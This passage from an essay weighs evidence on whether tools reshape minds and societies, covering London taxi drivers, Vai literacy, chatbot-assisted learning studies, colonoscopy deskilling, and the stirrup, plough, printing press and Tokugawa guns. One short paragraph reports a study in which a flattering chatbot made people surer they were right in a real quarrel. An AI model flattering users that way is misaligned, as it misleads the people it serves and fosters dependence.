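Gaining this skill seems to have made the drivers worse at some other memory tasks. Those who qualified became worse than the untrained men at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour. In an earlier study, *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, licensed drivers also remembered fewer word pairs than other people. Retired drivers show the opposite pattern, which hints that the brain may change back once the work stops.

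The Knowledge is a course of study rather than a tool, so the taxi drivers are evidence of how an adult brain can respond to the heavy demands of a man-made environment. Satellite navigation removes those demands. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) retested 13 drivers after three years and found that spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satellite navigation most. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result is what one would expect if spatial memory depends on practice.

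### Writing and reasoning among the Vai

Brain scans can't show whether readers reason differently. The British anthropologist Jack Goody thought that they do, or at least that literate societies do. Readers can lay two written arguments side by side and notice that they contradict each other, which is harder with spoken arguments because the words are gone once the speaker stops. Lists and tables, which hardly exist in speech, prompt people to ask which category a thing belongs to. Walter Ong, an American Jesuit and literary scholar, went further in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), arguing that writing restructures consciousness.

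Ong relied on interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria had conducted in Soviet Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told peasants that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Many who could not read refused to say, explaining that they had never been there. People with a little education answered easily. But they had learned to read and gone to school at about the same time, and schools spend years teaching children to answer questions about places they have never seen, so either literacy or schooling could have made the difference.

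The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling, and published the results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). They worked with the Vai of Liberia, who have had their own script, with a sign for each syllable, since the nineteenth century. The Vai learn it at home from a friend or relative and use it mainly for letters and simple records. Some also learn to read the Qur'an in Arabic, largely by reciting it, and some learn English at school. Many cannot read any script. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who read Vai but had never been to school with neighbours who could not read, and any difference between them was unlikely to come from schooling. They could also test what English schooling added and whether studying the Qur'an had similar effects.

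They gave people tests of sorting, memory and logic. Readers of Vai did no better than non-readers on most of them, including logical puzzles like Luria's. People who had been to a school taught in English did better on some and were especially good at explaining their answers.

Learning the script did improve a few skills similar to those used in reading and writing it. Its readers were better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, much as a letter-writer has to explain things to someone who isn't there. They were also better at understanding sentences spoken one syllable at a time, which is roughly what reading Vai requires, since the script does not mark where words end. People who had studied the Qur'an were better at memorising a list that grew by one word at a time.

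Goody objected that the Vai used their script for too few purposes to test his theory, since they had no libraries or scientific literature. This is fair, but it shifts the claim from the reader's mind to the society's books and habits of argument. The Vai evidence is harder to reconcile with Ong's claim about consciousness. If writing restructured the mind by itself, years of reading and writing letters should have had some general effect on how the Vai reason.

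None of this conflicts with the brain scans, because learning to read can change how the brain responds to letters and speech without making anyone better at logic.

### The Google effect

The effects of cognitive offloading are easy to confuse. A shopper who writes a list will usually do better with it than without it. She may not bother to memorise the items because she expects to have the list. After twenty years of writing lists, she might conceivably become worse at memorising anything. Only this last effect would mean that the tool had damaged an ability.

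The best-known claim about offloading memory to computers comes from *Google Effects on Memory*, by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011). In one experiment, people typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the statements later recalled more of them than those who thought it would save them. In another, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself. The team also asked people difficult questions and then had them name the colours in which various words appeared. People were slower with computer-related words such as "Google", possibly because the questions had made them think about computers.

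Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated experiments from 21 social-science papers in *Nature* and *Science*, mostly with far larger samples. From Sparrow's paper they repeated the colour-naming experiment and found no such effect, which counts against the idea that a hard question automatically makes people think of the internet. They didn't repeat the work on saved files, so their result doesn't bear on it.

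Later work on the saved files has been more favourable, though Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to trust the computer to save it. Storm and Sean Stone (2015) had already found that saving one file helped people remember the next. This looks more like a sensible use of limited effort than a decline in memory. These experiments were all short, so they can't show whether years of relying on a search engine weaken the ability to remember.

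### Ancestral and modern humans

| Practice | What changed | How large | How long it took | Inherited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, or slicing and pounding | Teeth, gut, perhaps the brain | Large, if the hypotheses are right | Unknown; the dates are disputed | Yes |
| Dairying | Adults' ability to digest milk | One trait, in about a third of people | Thousands of years | Yes |
| Learning to read | Responses to letters and speech | Large for letters, little or nothing for faces | Months to years | No |
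| Memorising London | The back of the hippocampus | Enough to show on a scan | Three to four years | No, and it may reverse |
| Reading and writing Vai | A few skills close to the script's uses | No general gain in reasoning | Not measured | No |
| Saving files on a computer | What people bother to remember | Modest, and only if they trust the computer | Minutes | No |

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast modern people with "pre-technological" ones and write that there are "few biological or physiological differences between ancestral and modern humans". But no humans were literally pre-technological, since stone tools are more than two million years old and *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old. The biological differences between the last ancestor without tools and people today are enormous, and tools probably helped cause them.

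Human genes have changed little in the past 10,000 years. The best-documented genetic change that a technology has caused in that time lets some adults drink milk without discomfort, and it has nothing to do with why people can now alter the climate. At a similar speed, natural selection would take thousands of years to adapt people to AI.

The word "physiological" is harder to defend, because a reader's brain works measurably differently from an illiterate person's. But children don't inherit the ability to read, so each generation learns it through schools and books. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean when they attribute human power to knowledge and tools.

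Their argument is weaker on what happens to an ability when people stop using it. The readers and the taxi drivers changed because they did the mental work themselves, and the evidence from retired drivers suggests that such changes need continued practice to last. A technology that did the work for them would remove the cause of these changes, though only experiments with AI tools can show how much ability people lose.

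## What AI tools have so far done to thinking and skill

Suppose a student does her homework with a chatbot for a term and then fails an exam without it. She may be out of the habit of working alone and recover within a week. She may never have learned that term's material, though she still could. Or she may have become worse at learning and reasoning in general, which would be much more serious. Researchers have shown that people can do worse once an AI tool is taken away and can fail to learn a skill while using one. Nobody has yet shown a lasting loss of general ability, but hardly any studies have run long enough to find one.

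### Practice with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty ordinary classrooms. Some pupils practised with a chatbot much like standard ChatGPT, some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI.

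The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 per cent, but its users scored 17 per cent lower on a test afterwards without it than pupils who had never had it. The tutoring version raised practice grades by 127 per cent, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reported that its users only matched the test scores of pupils who had practised alone. The test came in the same session as the practice, so it shows that pupils with the ordinary chatbot had learned less that day, but not whether they caught up later.

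*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss in adults. The researchers gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution, but they were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

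This study is the clearest case of people failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one, because no participant had it at the start. It came from Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want this result. But the sample was small, and participants took the quiz immediately after the task. Shen and Tamkin also paid them a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to read explanations.

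Fractions are different, since most adults learned them long ago. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to solve about a dozen fraction problems, with or without the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem without penalty. Another experiment used reading comprehension questions.

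| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The top row probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak performers from the unaided group but not from the group that could copy answers. When they repeated the experiment and screened people with an unaided pretest, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

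Liu and colleagues think instant answers teach people to expect quick results, so they give up sooner. A more mundane explanation is that the unaided group had just worked through eleven more problems by themselves and were warmed up. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, and they acknowledge that the effect might not last even a few hours.

### Asking for explanations

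AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose some students to be allowed to use AI. Everyone took a test without AI immediately afterwards, and the group allowed to use AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Graders also rated their unaided essays that week slightly higher, though chance could explain the difference.

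Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in much better essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. They made up only 9 per cent of the AI users, probably fewer than ten students, and they had chosen to use it that way.

Many comparisons between people who use AI and people who don't are less reliable because people chose for themselves whether to use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Some of those who asked may have done so because they were already worse at the puzzles.

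Experiments that give everyone the same tool but steer a random group towards one way of using it provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, which used hints, written guidance, compulsory note-taking and similar methods to keep learners thinking. In four, the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. (A rise of 0.2 would put an average student ahead of about 58 per cent of the class.) The other two found no clear gain.

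The effect on learning seems to depend on whether the student still does the mental work the exercise is meant to teach. A student who asks a chatbot to explain gene editing still has to understand and remember the explanation, but one who asks it to write the essay has very little left to do. In the repeated fractions experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had AI.

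Asking for hints prevented a loss there but produced no gain, and the same was true of the Turkish tutoring chatbot. Better teaching may be necessary for a gain. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) cites Greg Kestin and colleagues, who found that undergraduates learned substantially more physics from a purpose-built AI tutor than from active teaching in class, which is a demanding comparison. How people practise afterwards also matters. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks and found that those who regularly had to recall the material did better than those who studied with AI however they liked.

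### Homework over two years

Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time to study, but at home pupils can use AI to finish sooner. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent. After about two years of use, scores were 24 per cent lower in the high-school entrance exam and 18 per cent lower in the college entrance exam.

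The losses were mainly among the roughly 80 per cent of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it. AI users who spent as much time on homework as non-users scored about the same as them in exams. This fits the experiments and helps explain why the American undergraduates gained while the Chinese pupils lost.

But nobody assigned these pupils to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in pupils' scores after they adopted AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never did. This comparison accounts for fixed differences such as talent, but not for changes that coincide with adoption. A pupil who loses interest in school might start copying his homework from a chatbot and also do worse in exams, and all of the decline would be counted as an effect of the chatbot. The pupils also reported their own starting dates, although teachers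 had told them to check when they registered with each app.

The effect is also suspiciously large. A fall of 20 per cent in the monthly exams amounts to 1.4 standard deviations. *The 50 Percent Problem*, a commentary that accepts the findings and calls generative AI "cognitive cancer", puts the American loss in mathematics after the pandemic at about 0.25 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging a pupil's marks over many subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that by the more usual measure their effect is about half as large, which would still be nearly three times the pandemic figure. The estimated loss from five months of AI use fell from around 25 per cent in early 2023 to around 16 per cent by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

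According to *PAUSE* (2026), other researchers found a similar pattern in 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on problems that AI could do, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

Most of this looks like a failure to learn the syllabus. The slower fall in entrance-exam scores might reflect a deeper problem, but it could also have the same cause, because each year's schoolwork builds on the last. A pupil who copied last year's algebra will struggle with this year's without being any less able.

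### Doctors who already had the skill

The people in most of these studies were still learning. An expert could lose a skill that took years to acquire, and the best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of those performed in the three months before their four centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those performed in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal and notes that the season or the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

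*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss of skill in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 31.9 per cent of procedures before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI were about the same. The six experienced doctors' rates barely changed across the three stages.

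This trial has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The trial also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary improvement with experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary. They cite evidence that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI marks it, a habit doctors might drop once the marks are gone. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the AI, since it didn't improve their results.

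Experts may learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by David Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better work without it, but junior lawyers did not.

### Brain activity and general ability

People who fear that AI weakens thinking in general often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. The researchers called this "cognitive debt". They also reported that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they wrote without it in a final session, but only 18 people took part in that session, as *The Comprehension Gap in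 LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise Kosmyna and colleagues' small sample and analysis of the recordings. They also found inconsistencies in the results and think the paper omits details that other researchers would need to check it. Even if the recordings are sound, they don't show damage, because a brain will naturally be less active when it isn't composing an essay.

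Michael Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more tended to be worse at critical thinking. This doesn't establish that AI use weakened their thinking, because people who dislike hard thinking may also be more inclined to use AI.

### Company and dependence

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to have different kinds of text or voice conversations with ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk more. Every group used the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether using one made people lonelier.

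Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, yet wanted to use the chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues describe this as promoting dependence, but wanting to use a chatbot again after one conversation is much weaker than depending on it.

### Whether AI differs in kind from earlier tools

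So far, the losses of skill from AI look much like those from earlier tools. A pupil who copies from a chatbot gets no practice at algebra, just as a driver who follows satellite navigation gets no practice at finding the way. Liu and colleagues call AI a new kind of aid because it solves anything, rarely refuses and answers instantly. Even so, AI may differ from earlier tools only in how many skills people stop practising, if each loss is like the ones those tools caused.

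AI would differ in kind from earlier technologies if the harm spread to skills that people had not handed over. The Vai research gives some reason to doubt that it would. Reading and writing the script improved only a few closely related skills, so the effects of lost practice may be equally narrow. But if Liu and colleagues are right about persistence, someone used to instant answers should give up sooner on everything. Their experiments can't test this, because people did the same kind of problem before and after the AI was taken away. AI could also differ in kind if people handed over nearly all their skills, because they would no longer have to think hard about other things, as someone who hands over only one skill still does.

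To test whether AI affects skill differently from older tools, researchers could randomly assign people to spend a year with either a general chatbot or only older tools, such as calculators and satellite navigation. They would then test everyone without tools, on tasks people had handed over and tasks they had not, and repeat the tests six months later, after a period of unaided practice. If the chatbot group lost only the skills it had handed over, and regained them with practice, AI would be an ordinary tool that does more jobs. If the group also became worse at problems it had never given to a machine, and stayed worse, AI would be a different kind of tool from the earlier ones.

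Nobody seems to have run such a study. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews much of the same evidence and concludes that none of it can replace a delayed test of whether people can still check AI's work. It would also be hard to keep the comparison group from using AI for a year. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI for a single session used it anyway.

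## Whether technologies or institutions changed past societies

Researchers can randomly assign students to study with or without a chatbot, but historians can't run that kind of experiment to learn whether a technology such as the stirrup changed a whole society. They have to compare places that adopted the technology with places that didn't, and those places usually differed in other ways too. Their answers matter for AI because people have far more reason to argue about how to use it if a tool's effects depend on laws, churches and markets than if the tool itself determines the shape of society.

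Scholars have famously claimed that the stirrup, the plough and the printing press changed past societies. The causal evidence is poor for the stirrup and much better for the other two.

### The stirrup

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup brought feudalism to western Europe. A rider without stirrups who drives a lance into an enemy at speed may well fall off backwards. With stirrups and a high-backed saddle, he can hold the lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the galloping horse. White thought the stirrup reached the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, in the early eighth century, and that their leader Charles Martel realised what it could do. Most free men could not afford warhorses and armour, so Martel seized Church land and gave it to followers who promised to fight on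 horseback. In White's account, these grants created the core of feudalism, a class of landed warriors who owed service to a lord.

White's argument holds only if the stirrup arrived at the right time, riders used it to fight in the new way, and Martel handed out land for that reason. In a 1963 review, the historians R. H. Hilton and P. H. Sawyer called the argument "a chain of obscure and dubious deductions from scanty evidence". By Martel's time the Franks had largely stopped burying men with their equipment, so graves provide little evidence of when riders began to use stirrups. White relied partly on changes in weapons and in the words for mounting a horse, which could have had other causes. Bernard Bachrach later argued that Martel's campaigns consisted mostly of sieges and fighting on foot. The Bayeux Tapestry, made more than three centuries after Martel, still shows many Norman horsemen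 holding their lances overarm.

Other societies had the stirrup but did not develop Frankish feudalism. Chinese riders used stirrups by the fourth century, and a Byzantine military manual recommended them around 600. White noted that the Anglo-Saxons also had stirrups but went on fighting on foot. He wrote that "a new device merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". That is sensible, but it greatly weakens his causal claim, because something about the Franks must then explain why they used the stirrup as they did. Many medievalists now doubt that "feudalism" was ever a single system, so even the effect is uncertain.

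### The plough

In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup suggested that the plough had turned farming into men's work. Guiding a plough and its animals takes grip and upper-body strength, and is hard to do while minding a small child. Hoeing takes less strength and is easier to interrupt, so women did more of the field work where people used hoes. Boserup thought that ploughing moved women into the home, and that people came to believe women belonged there.

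Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested whether such beliefs have lasted in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They combined records of how 1,265 ethnic groups traditionally lived with data on the languages people speak today to estimate how much of each country's population descends from plough users. The share of women in the labour force, which averaged about 51 per cent, was about 15 percentage points lower in countries where everyone's ancestors had ploughed than in otherwise similar countries where nobody's had. The share of firms with a woman among their owners was lower by a similar amount. Women also held slightly fewer seats in parliament, though chance could explain that difference.

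Causation might run the other way, since a society that already kept women at home might have been readier to adopt a tool that suited men. To address this, Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops each group's land could support. A plough helps a lot with wheat, barley and rye, which require farmers to prepare large fields in a short season, but much less with sorghum and millet. Soil and climate determine which of these cereals grow well, and views about women don't affect either. The team predicted plough use from crop suitability alone, compared it with women's work today, and found a larger estimated effect than before.

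"On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" examines the daughters of immigrants to the United States, who grew up under American laws and in the American economy. Those whose parents came from plough-farming societies were less likely to have jobs. This suggests that families pass on beliefs about women's work long after they have stopped ploughing.

The crop method works only if having land suited to wheat affected women's lives solely through the plough. Regions suited to wheat may also have had stronger states or different rules about inheriting land, and the researchers could adjust only for factors that had been measured, such as the number of levels in a group's political hierarchy. Neighbouring countries also resemble each other for many reasons, so a hundred countries provide much less evidence than a hundred independent experiments. Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that many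 studies of this kind overstate their certainty for that reason.

Still, the evidence that the plough changed societies is stronger than the evidence that the stirrup did. The plough seems to have pushed societies toward lower female employment without making that outcome permanent. Swedes' ancestors ploughed for thousands of years, but Sweden now has one of the highest rates of female employment in the world, helped by public childcare and separate taxation of husbands and wives.

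### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by the early 1450s. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing helped make the Reformation and modern science possible. Scribes introduced new mistakes with every copy, whereas a printer could produce hundreds of nearly identical copies and correct errors in the next edition. Scholars in different cities could therefore discuss the same diagram or table. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could compare tables based on Ptolemy with tables based on Copernicus without travelling to find either.

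Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the press did not make books reliable. Early printers pirated each other's work and made many errors. An English Bible of 1631 omitted the "not" from "Thou shalt not commit adultery." Johns argued that readers came to trust print because people worked to make it trustworthy. The London printers' guild, for instance, policed who could print what, and the Royal Society vouched for scientific reports.

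Johns is right that books could be reliable only if the people behind them were. But it is hard to see how anyone could have built the same trust around manuscripts. Two astronomers can settle a dispute about a table only if the table is the same in both their copies.

The economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) tried to measure some of the press's effects by comparing European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that didn't. The printing cities had not been growing faster before the press arrived, but over the next century their populations grew by at least 20 percentage points more, and perhaps by as much as 60. Printers may have chosen towns that were about to prosper, so Dittmar also compared towns by their distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. At first, few people outside Gutenberg's circle knew how to cast good type, and those who did tended to set up shop nearby. Towns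 closer to Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth before printing, but closer towns grew faster afterwards.

Jared Rubin (2014) used the same method to study religion. He estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. The effect is large, but having a press did not determine a city's religion. Venice and Paris, two of the greatest printing centres in Europe, stayed Catholic.

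Both studies rely on distance from Mainz, so they would overstate the effect of the press if being near the Rhineland helped towns prosper or turn Protestant for some other reason. Dittmar also compares towns with one another, and some of the growth in printing towns may have come from people moving there from towns without a press. In that case, Europe as a whole could have gained much less than the printing towns did.

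The Ottoman Empire, though a powerful state, made little use of printing for more than two centuries. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, but nobody opened a press there for Turkish books in Arabic script until Ibrahim Müteferrika did so in the 1720s. He published only seventeen titles. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argued in 2012 that sultans depended on religious scholars for their legitimacy, and that printing threatened those scholars' control of knowledge. The Ottomans quickly adopted guns, which posed no such threat.

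That contrast is good evidence that institutions matter, because the same state treated two foreign inventions differently. It is less clear which institution was responsible. Older books often say that sultans banned printing on pain of death, but historians have struggled to find the decrees. Printers may have expected too few customers, since few people could read and there were many skilled scribes. Arabic type also needed hundreds of pieces because the letters join and change shape.

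### Choice and competition

Social constructivists in the sociology of technology hold that people's interests and arguments settle what a technology becomes. In 1984, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker illustrated this with the bicycle, arguing that nothing in the early machines showed which design would prevail. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s excited athletic young men partly because it was dangerous, but many women and older riders saw it only as a machine that threw people over the handlebars. The low bicycle with air-filled tyres prevailed only after it had satisfied both groups, because the tyres proved faster as well as more comfortable.

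In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested that constructivists and determinists can both be right, depending on the scale. Someone who studies one workshop over ten years will see people arguing and choosing, while someone who studies many societies over several centuries will see that those with weak armies and poor economies tend to lose territory, copy their rivals or disappear. Dafoe calls the process behind this pattern "military-economic adaptationism". If one kingdom gains an advantage by conscripting peasants and giving them guns, its neighbours must do something similar or risk conquest, even if all of them would prefer the old way of fighting. Firms face milder pressure of the same kind, as the California tomato growers did when the harvester arrived.

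Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that governments speed up the adoption of new technology when they fear attack or coercion by others. They find that, over about two hundred years, adoption was faster when power was spread among more rivals. But the world has only one international system at a time, so this period offers only a few distributions of power to compare.

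Dafoe's account predicts that societies with fewer dangerous rivals are freer to refuse a technology. The Ottomans only partly fit this prediction. They had dangerous rivals and immediately adopted the weapon that mattered, but they went without Turkish printing for well over two centuries and remained a great power for much of that time. Competition may therefore select more slowly for technologies whose benefits are spread over generations than for those that win battles.

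### Firearms in Japan

Japan provides a better test, because competition there was intense, then almost vanished, then returned. According to the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths were copying them within a couple of years. By 1592, when Japan invaded Korea, about a third of its soldiers carried firearms.

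Guns arrived in Japan at about the time its armies and governments were growing, as they were in Europe. In *Guns and Government*, Morillo (1995) treats the two regions as a "virtual historical experiment" on whether gunpowder caused the change. He argues that the Japanese case suggests stronger governments, rather than guns, drove the military revolution. The two regions differed in so many ways that the comparison is weaker than an experiment. But his conclusion is consistent with Dafoe's, since lords fighting for survival had good reason to build strong governments with or without guns.

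The Tokugawa family ended the wars by defeating its rivals in 1600, and three years later it founded a government that ruled until the 1860s. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. Campaigners still repeat this story. If a whole country really abandoned a superior weapon because its warriors found it dishonourable, that would be strong evidence against technological determinism.

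Most of the story that Japan gave up the gun is wrong. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that Japanese historians have rejected it since the 1980s because the archives contain many records of guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned more than 1,000 firearms and warriors only 200. Peasants used them mainly to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. The "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered peasants to surrender weapons of every kind, but officials concentrated on swords, which marked a man as a warrior. After a major rebellion in 1637–8, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, and his successor returned them the following year.

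Japan stopped using guns in war and nearly stopped trying to improve them. The Tokugawa government restricted gunmaking from 1607, and production in the city of Sakai fell steeply in the later seventeenth century. Japanese officials had seen flintlocks, which fire without a lit cord, by 1643, but the weapon never spread. Warriors turned marksmanship into a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls. Perrin therefore mistook a halt in military development for disarmament.

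The corrected story is better evidence for the constructivists than Perrin's was. It shows that people can use the same kind of gun to kill each other in one century and to frighten boar in the next. Enomoto attributes the low level of violence to several institutions. Courts settled boundary disputes that villages had once fought over. Under an ordinance of 1610, the government threatened to wipe out any village whose people used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel about land or water. Villagers vetted who could hold a licensed gun, and turned down one man because they thought him selfish. Lords and peasants also seem to have had an unwritten agreement not to shoot each other, so peasants who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. The records are far better than anything Perrin had, though they come disproportionately from places where officials kept good registers.

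Dafoe's account explains why the arrangement could last and why it ended. Japan was an archipelago with no serious foreign enemy for two centuries, and one family had defeated all the others. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese gunners still had weapons much like those of 1600. Rival domains then bought modern rifles as fast as they could, and some of them overthrew the Tokugawa in 1868.

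In *The Gunpowder Age*, Andrade (2016) argues that Europe had better guns than China by the first Opium War because a century of warfare had led Europeans to improve theirs, while China had been relatively peaceful for a long time. After its defeats, China built shipyards, factories and an armoured steam fleet, but it still lost to Japan in 1894–5. Andrade blames that loss on China's political institutions. Competition pushed China to adopt the technology but did not make its government able to use it well.

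Japan's case also complicates Dafoe's account, because the Tokugawa government was partly responsible for the weak competition. It expelled most Europeans, restricted foreign trade, and forced the lords to spend much of their income on travelling to the capital and keeping households there. The lords' wives and heirs had to live there permanently, in effect as hostages. Institutions can therefore determine how much competition there is, as well as how people respond to it.

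A sceptic could object that Tokugawa Japan is too remote to teach us anything about AI. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought that the path of technology was more predictable in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China, because a market economy pushed it in a definite direction. *No True Scotland*, an essay on technological history and AI, argues that nobody has found a principled way to exclude premodern societies as evidence, and that slower change can make the effects of a single invention easier to isolate. This is a good reason to count Japan as evidence that a society can divert a technology. But it doesn't answer Heilbroner's point, because Japan did so when it had few rivals, and a country developing AI today has many.

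### Who could steer AI

If competition limits choice, some effects of AI should be easier to control than others. The table gives a rough ordering, judged from these cases rather than measured.

| Effect of AI | Who could steer it | Pressure from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| How pupils use chatbots | Teachers, schools, education ministries | Low for a school, higher for pupils competing in exams |
| How safe self-driving cars must be | National road-safety agencies | Moderate |
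| Which decisions firms hand to AI | Legislatures, courts, unions | High, though a law can bind every firm in a country at once |
| How much authority armies give to AI | Rival governments, acting together | Very high |

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe uses self-driving cars as an example of a fairly manageable problem. Agencies that regulate traffic already exist, people broadly agree that they should exist, and most of the harm from an unsafe car falls within one country. The agencies would have to learn new methods, such as testing driving software in simulators, but nobody would need to invent a new kind of institution.

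Weapons are at the other extreme. Dafoe describes how the US Department of Defense long favoured keeping a person in control of each decision, though even supporters of that policy conceded that it could not be kept where a response had to be instant. He calls the broader danger "value erosion". When something people care about, such as safety, privacy or equality, conflicts with a competitive advantage, competitors may have to sacrifice it to keep up, even if none of them wants to.

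Dafoe uses a simple model to illustrate how far a race could go. In it, two rivals keep raising the level of risk until one backs down. If a leader thinks winning would improve on the present as much as a nuclear war would worsen it, then under standard assumptions that leader should be willing to accept up to a 33 per cent chance of nuclear war. This figure comes from the model and is not a forecast for any real race. But Dafoe thinks real leaders could do worse, because they may be overconfident or unable to see what risks the other side is taking.

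AI would also be harder to give up than the matchlock. The Tokugawa could restrict gunmaking by watching a few towns, and Japan's economy did not depend on better guns. *Engines of Power* argues that the deepest military changes come from general-purpose technologies such as steam, electricity and computers, rather than from particular weapons. A government that gave up such a technology to keep it out of its army would lose its benefits for factories and hospitals. It could still restrict particular uses, as Japan restricted shooting at people but let farmers keep their guns.

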